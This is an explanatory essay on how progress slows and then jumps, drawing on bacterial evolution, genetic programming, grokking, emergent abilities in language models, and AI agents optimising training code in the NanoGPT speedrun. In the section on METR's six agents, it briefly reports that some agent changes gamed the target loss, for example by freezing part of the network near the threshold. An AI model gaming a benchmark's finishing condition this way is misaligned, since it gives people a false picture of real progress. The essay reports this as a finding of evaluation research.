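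A new task can bring back fast gains. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* describes bacteria that evolved for 1,000 generations in a medium short of nitrogen instead of carbon. Their fitness in that medium rose by 56%. Lenski's populations took at least 20,000 generations to gain as much in their original medium. Other bacteria that evolved for 1,000 generations in Lenski's medium did not improve measurably.

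### The citrate breakthrough

Lenski's medium contains a second possible food, citrate, with about 12 molecules of it for each molecule of glucose, because a 1950 recipe called for that much and later laboratories never changed it. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and for 31,000 generations none of the 12 populations did. Then cells in one population started to, and by generation 33,000 their descendants dominated the flask.

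Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, asked whether citrate use was a lucky accident that could have evolved at any time. They thawed bacteria from many points in that population's past and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared only rarely, and never in bacteria from before generation 20,000, so some earlier change must have made it more likely.

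Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, looked for that change by inserting the first citrate mutation into strains from different periods. The mutation let the cells that originally acquired it use only a little citrate, which made them about 2% fitter. To the researchers' surprise, it also seemed to make the experiment's original ancestor about 1% fitter, though this was close to the smallest difference they could detect. It harmed 11 of 23 strains from the intervening generations, and cut fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11.

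An advantage of 1% was not enough in the early years, because any cell that began to use citrate would have lost to competitors gaining far more from mutations that improved their use of glucose. Later the gains from glucose became small enough for weak citrate users to survive until further mutations made them better at using citrate. Diminishing returns on glucose therefore helped make the breakthrough possible. The same may happen in technology if people take a crude new approach seriously only once the established one has stopped improving quickly, although a result from one flask is weak evidence for a general rule.

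The rarity of the breakthrough may also depend on the strain Lenski started with. Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, object that his strain lacks a working copy of a key gene. They think all 12 flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if he had chosen K12, another common laboratory strain. If they are right, the long wait was specific to his starting strain. Such dependence on the starting point is expected when a search proceeds from the current design, but it weakens any claim that innovations of this kind are rare in general.

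Lenski and colleagues excluded the citrate population from their test of the power law because the standard competition no longer works for it. The smooth fitness curves, which average the nine remaining populations, therefore leave out the largest innovation of the experiment.

### Evolution in software

Programs can also evolve, and a computer can record every step. In the Avida system, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave extra time to programs that performed logical operations on the numbers they received. They gave the most time for the hardest operation, EQU, which checks bit by bit whether two numbers match.

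EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, where only EQU earned a reward, it never evolved. The first programs to perform it differed from their parents by one or two mutations, so the ability appeared abruptly. But those last mutations worked only because of many earlier ones, most of which had spread because they helped with simpler operations or did no harm. A few had been harmful when they first appeared. The experimenters chose the size of the final jump when they decided to multiply a program's processor time by 32 for performing EQU.

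Lenski's bacteria inspired William Langdon and Wolfgang Banzhaf to run genetic programming for as long as they could. In genetic programming, a computer breeds programs by swapping pieces between the more successful ones. Most researchers stop after about 100 generations, but *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019) describes runs of up to 100,000. It also cites an earlier researcher's warning that results from 100 generations could not safely be extended to 3,000.

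Whether improvement continued depended on the task. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) dealt with a logical function of six bits, which has only 64 possible inputs, so a program that gets all 64 right cannot score any higher. The 2019 paper reports that in such runs every program in a population often had the same fitness for many generations, even though no two programs were identical. When the programs had to approximate a mathematical curve instead, they could always reduce the remaining error a little more, and improvements continued.

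They also became harder to find. Langdon and Banzhaf (2022), in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, extended the runs to as many as a million generations and found that the depth of the programs limited innovation. These programs are nested formulas, and after enough generations the nesting can go thousands of levels deep. A change near the bottom affects the output only through every calculation above it, and rounding or multiplication by a very small number may erase its effect along the way. Most trials then have no effect on the result. Langdon and Banzhaf concluded that very deep structures resist further learning, and they favoured shallower designs whose parts stay closer to the output.

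### Sudden generalisation after a long plateau

Training a neural network is another search from the current design. At each step, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal values to reduce its loss, a measure of how poor its predictions are. In language models, the final loss falls very regularly as scale increases. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that it fell by about 5% each time the number of these values doubled, as long as there was enough data and computing power. This is a power law with steeply diminishing returns, but it does not show that networks also acquire their skills smoothly.

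Small networks can behave very differently, improving on a test only after a long delay. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on part of each of several arithmetic tables and tested them on the rest. One network had almost perfect scores on the training entries within 1,000 steps, but showed hardly any sign of handling the others until about step 100,000. Its test score then rose, and was almost perfect after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Someone judging the network by its test score after 50,000 steps would have had little reason to continue the run.

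In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening inside such a network during the plateau. Their network learned clock addition, in which the total returns to zero at a fixed number. It first memorised the answers, then over thousands of steps gradually built a general method that represents each number as a rotation and adds the angles. The test score stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. The training procedure constantly pushed the network's internal numbers towards zero, and when this eventually removed the memorised answers, the score rose sharply.

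Biologists had proposed hidden change of this kind to explain sudden advances after long stasis, and here researchers could watch it happen. They first had to reverse-engineer the finished network, because they could not measure the growth of its general method without knowing what that method was. The cases are also small and artificial, with a fixed table of examples and far more training than is needed to memorise them.

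### Do abilities really appear abruptly?

In large language models, the argument has been about scale rather than training time. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance while larger ones did much better. If such jumps are common, a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do.

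Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If errors in the digits are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-digit accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per digit | Answers entirely correct |
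|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who tracked only the right-hand column would see almost no improvement until accuracy per digit passed 70%, and then a steep climb. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the claimed jumps in a large collection of tasks came from all-or-nothing scores like this one. Several jumps disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit, and they could produce jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough score.

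Some turning points remain when performance is measured with continuous scores, which can change by any small amount. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides counting correct answers, it recorded two continuous scores: the probability each model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities. All three measures stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain threshold, and then improved. The paper concluded that continuous scores can't remove the tipping point, and proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, whatever their size.

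The two results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a harsh score does not prove a jump in the underlying skill. The later paper found a case where performance on a gentler score also stays at the level of chance before it starts to improve, though the improvement may then be quite gradual.

Work since then has mostly refined the question. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a shift from asking whether a metric is continuous to asking what it shows about real mastery of the task. It also discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who attributed supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (the use of examples given in the prompt). On that account, a new ability may be an old one that the larger model can apply to more tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks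 whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it improving continuously. It also covers reasoning models, which learn by trial and reward to solve problems in many steps, and describes a shift during their training from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

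The right score depends on the purpose. The smooth score is better for forecasting because it gives earlier warning. But a bank has no use for a ten-digit total with one wrong digit, and a program with one faulty line may not run. When a task needs many correct steps in a row, smooth progress in each step can bring a real, sudden change in what the system is good for, even though nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

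### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

A smooth loss curve could also be the sum of many jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. They assume that it learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and that this frequency follows a power law, with the kth quantum useful at a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1).

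If α = 0.5, the 100th piece comes up a thousandth as often as the first. Once a network has learned the first n pieces, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the others, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to n^−α. The network must therefore learn four times as many pieces to halve that loss. It learns each piece in a jump, but the overall loss appears to fall smoothly because there are many pieces and each later one has little effect on the average.

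If the number of pieces a network can hold is proportional to its size, then a network four times as large has half the avoidable loss. Data are a tighter limit, because a piece must appear some minimum number of times before a network can learn it, and rare pieces appear only in very large collections of text. With D examples, the number of learnable pieces grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α at 0.5, halving the loss takes eight times as much data.

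Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial tasks they had built to contain separate skills. Their evidence for real language models is weaker. They used the internal signals that drive training to sort a model's predictions into clusters, and treated each cluster as a skill. They found "tentatively" that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law the theory requires.

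Later theory still treats overall improvement as the sum of progress on many subtasks, but questions whether networks learn each one in a sudden jump. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from the structure of the data, whereas Michaud and colleagues had to assume one. In its model, networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel, instead of finishing one before starting the next.

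*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from waiting times. A network moves from one rough method to a better one by crossing a barrier, and the average wait rises exponentially with the barrier's height. If high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones, the waits follow a power law, with many short waits and a few enormous ones. A researcher with only the loss curve can't tell these explanations apart, because all of them produce roughly the same straight line on logarithmic axes.

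A language model's loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so it should be smooth even if the model learns every skill suddenly. The average therefore hides the information that matters most for predicting breakthroughs. Progress on a single skill that other work depends on isn't averaged in this way, so it can be abrupt, much like progress at the single bottleneck in McNerney and colleagues' model.

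### When the search rules can change

In nearly all these experiments, success did not speed up the search. Lenski's bacteria go through 6.6 generations a day however fit they become, because the daily dilution fixes that number. In genetic programming, success even slowed the search, because the programs grew and larger programs take longer to test. In the 2019 paper, program size grew somewhat more slowly than the square of the number of generations, so a run of ten times as many generations could end with programs almost a hundred times as large.

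Several of Lenski's populations lost part of their ability to repair DNA and began to mutate much more often than their ancestor. This created a simple form of feedback, because natural selection had more variants to try in each generation. The effect on fitness was small. Three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested had high mutation rates, and their fitness rose by an average of 5.9% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The other six gained 4.7%, and with so few populations the difference could be chance. Most extra mutations are harmful, and many of the beneficial ones are lost to clonal interference.

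Evolution does not always favour a faster search, either. In *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility*, simulated organisms pass on their own mutation rate, which can also mutate. In the first experiment the rate fell steadily, even though the target kept changing. The paper raised the possibility of the rate reaching zero, after which fitness could no longer rise without limit. A high mutation rate helps a lineage find improvements in the long run, but it damages offspring that would otherwise do well, and selection acts on that damage immediately.

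Walsh's distinction between being good at a task and being good at improving also applies within a single training run. If a language model learns to write training code halfway through, the old code still trains it until the run ends. The model's new skill can improve training only when a person or an AI agent installs better code for the next run.

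## Experiments in which AI agents improve AI code and training

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it work through many steps on its own, such as editing files, starting experiments and reading results. Agents can already write and test the code that trains a new network, so researchers have begun to measure how much agents can improve that code and how soon they run out of improvements. For comparison, several researchers use a contest that people have competed in since 2024.

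### The NanoGPT speedrun

In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest code holds the record. Jordan took the target from a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained in 45 minutes. Contestants may change almost anything except the data, but they must submit enough runs to show that luck doesn't explain the result. The table lists some of the first 21 records.

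| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes | Cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | Karpathy's version | 45 | |
| 2 | June 2024 | Better settings and position encoding | 31.4 | 30% |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon, a new optimiser | 24.9 | 21% |
| 5 | October 2024 | Several known design changes together | 15.2 | 32% |
| 12 | November 2024 | A new software library, FlexAttention | 5.03 | 30% |
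| 18 | January 2025 | One setting lowered from 30 to 15 | 3.4 | 5% |
| 21 | January 2025 | Smaller batches of text | 2.93 | 2% |

The first 20 improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the training time by an average of 13% each. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, followed the contest up to record 77 in March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes. This works out to an average cut of 1.3% for each of the later 56 records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from part of this period, each of which saved roughly half a second to four seconds.

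Muon is an optimiser, the rule for adjusting the network after each batch of text. It arrived after four months without a new record, and nine more records followed within seven weeks. The apparent plateau may only mean that few people were trying, since the log lists hardly any contestants besides Jordan before Muon.

The largest steps were not the most original. METR rated Muon a breakthrough because it was later used to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2, yet two of the steps in the table that saved more time than Muon came from adopting known techniques and a ready-made library. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate account for a 21-fold speed-up out of the 31-fold total. Most of the early records used published research, and the log leaves out the effort that went into it. This partly explains why the early gains were so steep, since later contestants had to invent more.

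In a further study, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the gains took. Two prolific contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code, then scaled the estimates up to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours per 1% since record 19, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before record 19, when contestants were mostly importing ideas, each 1% cost about $200.

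After record 19, the hours of work needed to cut training time by 1% hardly rose, even though training became about twice as fast. In Jones's equation, this would put β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, near zero. Returns did diminish when measured in seconds saved, because 1% of three minutes is twice as much as 1% of a minute and a half. METR doubts that the hours per 1% would stay flat over a wider range, and its estimate of the hours is rough. One of the two contestants estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussions, which the 142 hours exclude.

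The contest has some feedback because faster training code also shortens the contestants' own experiments. A full trial took 45 minutes at the start and now takes less than a minute and a half. But the contestants rarely waited for their computers. One of the two METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had used only $3,000 to $4,000 worth of computing.

### METR's six agents

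METR then gave six AI models the code of record 78, which trains a model in 85.56 seconds, and let each work alone for up to five days with a budget of up to $10,000. The budget covered the AI model's running costs and the chips for its experiments, and in most runs the experiments used 70–90% of it.

Each agent could time its code any number of times, and METR tracked the best score so far. The best score tends to improve even when the code doesn't, because training times vary and some runs in a long series will be fast by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress in this way, but when METR re-ran their final code, it was no faster than at the start. The newer GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

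METR summarises each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, though both figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people need only $1,000 for each 1% of improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000 it rises to $14,400.

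The newer agents made rapid gains at first, then slower ones. Each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain, into the thousands of dollars. Growth of this kind keeps slowing but never stops, and a budget of $10,000 is too small to distinguish it from growth that eventually reaches a limit. Lenski needed tens of thousands of generations to make the same distinction for his bacteria.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The best change was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by examining how long its training steps took. Some of the rejected changes exploited the target loss at which a run finishes, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss came within 0.001 of it. The maintainer described much of the rest as "fiddling with knobs", and GPT-5.5 produced about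 650 variants of that sort.

METR's design tests whether an agent working alone can improve code after people have already made the easy improvements. It doesn't measure how much faster people work with an agent's help, which might matter more. The result also depends on the starting point. Record 78 already included some improvements made by agents, which probably left less for METR's agents to find. An earlier starting point can inflate the result instead, because agents may remember later improvements from their training. In trial runs from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 set out to apply "known speedrun improvements" it remembered.

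Agents have also set official records. Four of the first 77 are credited to an AI system and a human partner. METR rated none of the four as deep, but didn't find them very different from human records of the same months. One system found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that an automated system from the developer Recursive later cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. At METR's rate, that 2.8% reduction would have taken a person about 44 hours. A record alone can't be placed on a cost curve like METR's, because it doesn't show how many attempts failed before it.

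### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

Google's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's language model, to propose changes to a program, and repeatedly builds on the versions that score best. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and freed 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity by improving how jobs are scheduled. The faster code helps to train Gemini, so there is real feedback, though it is probably weak. If that code took up a tenth of the training time, making it 23% faster would speed up training overall by only about 2%.

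Announcements like Google's show that agents can improve code that experts have already tuned. But they are weak evidence of how often this happens because, as METR warns, developers mostly report their successes.

Karpathy's autoresearch experiment of March 2026 also recorded failed changes. An agent repeatedly edited the code that trains a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, testing each change for about five minutes on one chip. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, or roughly half a per cent per change. Random draws from a fixed distribution would have set only about seven records in 700 trials. The agent did better, as expected of a search that builds on its current design. Karpathy said that the gains were real and that he hadn't found them himself, but he did not consider them ground-breaking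 research.

Further improvement on the task was still possible. According to *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Recursive's system has since reached the same loss 1.3 times as fast as the best previous result.

### Why an agent gains quickly and then stalls

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the upper branches. Let s be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, x the money spent on the agent, and y the money spent on people. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is then

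s·e^(−ax − hy) + (1 − s)·e^(−hy)

where a and h are the rates at which the agent and the people find what is left. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. As an invented example, suppose that s is 0.3 and that, with spending measured in thousands of dollars, a is 1 and h is 0.1.

| Money spent | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
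|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $3,400. A second $3,000 agent run would add only 1.4% to the 29% that the first one found, because the first run already found nearly all the gains an agent could find. A second $3,000 spent on people would add 19%. So even when one agent can match one person's work for a week, two agents may not match two people.

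The cheapest plan in this example is to spend $1,350 on the agent and everything after that on people. The people then find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per dollar as they would have without the agent. In this model, the agent raises the level of technology once but doesn't change its later growth rate. Economists who treat AI as a multiplier on research effort would instead expect a lasting acceleration.

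A stronger model can make more of the possible improvements. If s rises from 0.3 to 0.4, another tenth of all improvements becomes possible for the agent, and a new run produces another burst of progress before it also stalls. These bursts resemble the growth spurts that occur when AI helps with some steps of training more than others, but here they come from better agents. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than this because developers release models often and people also use them as assistants.

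METR's curves have roughly the shape the model predicts, but they don't independently confirm it, because METR designed its measure partly around the model and a logarithmic curve would fit as well. The size of an agent's contribution is also uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one part of their paper that agents in March 2026 could add about a week of professional work to well-optimised code, and in another part about a month. On the speedrun, the 1.5% from Opus 4.8 corresponds to about three working days.

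The model also assumes that the boundary between low and high apples stays fixed while people work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests it moves. The AI company let agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carry out about 10,000 runs in two weeks. They worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. The Claude agent got down to 3,100 steps in its first session and 3,040 in a later one, but by then people had overtaken it. When it resumed with their new methods to build on, it got down to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people.

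In a separate session, Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents were good at tuning and combining methods, and each method people published gave them more to combine. A stalled agent may therefore start making progress again without being changed. Cunningham and Shetty mention this effect but leave it out of their equation.

### From one model to the next

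Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, so the speedup doubled about four times in eleven months.

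Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4. If each further fourfold speed-up took as long, a factor of 52 would take 11 to 23 hours, and more if returns diminished. The result is well beyond a day's human work, but Anthropic gives no figure for what people would achieve in a month. It also warns against treating 52 as a real-world speed-up, because the number depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Record 78 of the speedrun left very little, and Opus 4.8 gained 1.5% on it. Anthropic's test is useful for comparing models, but its final scores don't show where each model's progress flattened.

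Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* offers evidence on both questions. It covers 153 runs by 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which METR had not tested, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The agents worked on the step-counting version of the speedrun without internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600.

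| Model | Steps after one day | Fewest steps | Days of work | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next seven to eight days, so its daily progress fell to about an eighth of the initial rate. Opus 4.8 slowed much less, but its run was much shorter. Fable 5 got slightly further in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three, so the choice of model made more difference than a few extra days.

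These are each model's best runs, and Prime Intellect extended the ones that looked promising, so luck partly affects the ranking. Newer models may also remember more of the published methods, as Opus 4.7 did in METR's trial runs. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The newer models were getting better at finding improvements that people had already found, and it is unclear whether they would improve as quickly beyond the human record.

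Most of the models had similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the gap between them largely to how well they ran their experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, even when their own programming error had caused it. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and returned to failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 combined changes that were harmful individually but helpful together. This is a way to escape a local peak, like the double swaps that kept Kauffman and Levin's simulated search going after single swaps stopped working.

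Some agents also improved their own way of searching. One of the programs that Prime Intellect used to run the models lets them keep their own software running between steps. Kimi K3 used this program to write tools that built variants of the training code, launched them and compared the results. It closed 52% of the gap this way, compared with 46% in a standard coding program. The difference could be chance because there were so few runs, and the language model itself did not change. Ord expects quick loops like this to stop producing gains early.

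### Open-ended questions

All these contests have a fixed score that a computer can check, whereas researchers often have to decide what is worth trying. Anthropic tested agents on a more open-ended problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak supervisor, and 100% meant doing as well as the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

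The agents had many more hours than the researchers, so the comparison is better evidence of what agents can do than of how efficient they are. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Because the score stopped near 97%, the experiment can't show whether the agents would have kept making discoveries on a problem without an upper limit.

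Anthropic has also compared Claude's research judgement with that of its staff. It took 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The newer model's judgement seems to be better, but these results don't show that a model could direct a research project alone.

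### The condition for self-sustaining improvement

In the contests, a better GPT-2 does nothing for the agent that produced it. Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to the case where agents work on AI itself. Each generation of agents picks every apple within its reach, and the reach of the next generation grows in proportion to the total picked so far, once that total has passed a minimum. Without further human work, improvement then sustains itself only if

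b × f > 1

Here f is the density of improvements at the limit of the agent's reach, and b is how much each improvement extends the reach of the next generation. Suppose a new generation reaches 10 points higher than the last. If f is 0.8, it finds 8 points of new improvements, and if b is 1.5, these extend its successor's reach by 12 points. Each rise is then 1.2 times the one before, since that is the product of f and b. If improvements are sparser higher up and f falls to 0.5, a rise of 10 points leads to one of 7.5, then 5.6, and all the rises after the first add up to no more than 30 points. An acceleration can therefore begin where improvements are plentiful and die out where they are sparser. The model describes change per generation, so the pace in years also depends on how long each generation takes.

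The experiments give some idea of what lies within an agent's reach, but very little of b. Reach clearly grew between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, but the results don't show how much of that growth came from earlier agents and how much from human researchers and larger computers. To measure b, a developer would have to build two versions of the next model, one with agents' improvements and one without, and compare how well they do research. AlphaEvolve's faster training code went back into Gemini, but by itself it only makes the next Gemini cheaper to train. It extends Gemini's reach only if Google spends the savings on a better model.

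## Historical records of single technologies and algorithms

Prime Intellect's longest agent run lasted less than nine days, whereas coal price records go back 150 years and building height records go back several thousand. These longer records can show what happened long after the easy gains ran out.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a formula for the learning curve in aircraft production. Wright's law makes unit cost a power of x, the total number of units made so far:

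cost = Bx^(−w)

B is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how fast the cost falls. The typical drop of 20% for each doubling of total output corresponds to a w of 0.32. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Later researchers applied his law to technologies whose designs kept changing.

Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. In the general form of the law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however many units the industry makes.

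Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and checking the forecast against what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. According to a passage from their summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Moore's law was close behind, and the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% a year. The error itself therefore grew faster the further ahead they looked. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

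*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the two laws coincide if total output grows exponentially, which explains the near tie. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by a constant 10.6% a year, as Moore's law requires. Over 20 years it falls by 89%, but total output has to rise about a thousandfold.

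If annual production then stopped growing, the next doubling of total output would take 2.9 years, the one after that 5.8 and the third 11.5. Under Wright's law, the yearly fall in cost would shrink, while under Moore's law it would stay at 10.6%. We can't tell the two laws apart from a record that covers only years of exponential growth. Such a record is also compatible with steeply diminishing returns, because each further 20% fall in cost requires making as many units as the industry has made in its whole history. Chip-makers, for example, kept Moore's law going by increasing their research effort many times over.

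Lower prices can also increase output, which creates a feedback loop. When prices follow costs, the percentage growth rate of total output keeps rising only if each 20% price cut more than doubles annual sales. Customers would then spend over 60% more on the product after each cut, which can't continue once the product takes up much of their income.

### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Technologies improve at very different rates. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares coal, nuclear power and solar panels. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Electricity from American nuclear plants generally costs two or three times as much as it did in the industry's early years. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013.

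Farmer and Lafond applied one forecasting method to 53 technologies. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises all later costs, whereas earlier work had usually assumed that costs return to the trend line. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and suppose that the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data. In the simplest version of the model, a forecast τ years ahead then has an error variance of

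K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from past shocks that distorted the estimate of the trend. Suppose a cost has fallen by 10% a year for 20 years, with yearly shocks of about 15%. The central forecast for 20 years ahead is 12% of today's cost, but the outcome will fall outside 5% to 31% about one time in three. Even if the true trend is still 10% a year, there is a 6% chance that the cost will be no lower in five years than it is today.

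Some of the 53 trends changed abruptly, but Farmer and Lafond found that such breaks were too small and rare to ruin the forecasts. Experts have sometimes done worse. For several decades, they underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three. Still, a method that assumes a constant trend and allows for large shocks is a poor tool for detecting runaway growth, because shocks of 15% a year would easily hide the difference between growth exponents of 0.9 and 1.1.

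### Steps and waits

The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis found many periods in which a technology's performance did not improve, followed by large spurts. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. Managers often assume that performance follows a single S-curve, so that a long slowdown means the technology has matured. An S-curve fitted to gas-discharge lamps during the stagnant years would have underestimated their maximum performance.

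In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built this pattern into a model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat for an irregular time and then rises by an irregular amount. They compared it with eight other models, including three S-curves and an exponential, on 25 technologies in six markets. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional methods, and Moore's law failed for at least one technology in every market. This finding conflicts less with Farmer and Lafond's results than it seems to, because their version of Moore's law gives each technology its own rate, allows for large shocks and deals only with cost.

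Flat stretches alone are weak evidence against an S-curve, because any series that tracks the best product so far is flat between records. Large gains after a long wait are better evidence. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with long average waits continued to improve in large steps, while those with many earlier steps improved in small, frequent ones. When more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps after longer waits, perhaps because money and researchers were split among them.

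Recent technologies also improved faster than old ones. Before looking at the data, Sood and colleagues had listed larger research budgets, more researchers and better tools among the reasons newer technologies might improve faster. Only better tools would count as feedback, and comparing old technologies with new ones does not show how much each of the three contributed.

### One trend from many S-curves

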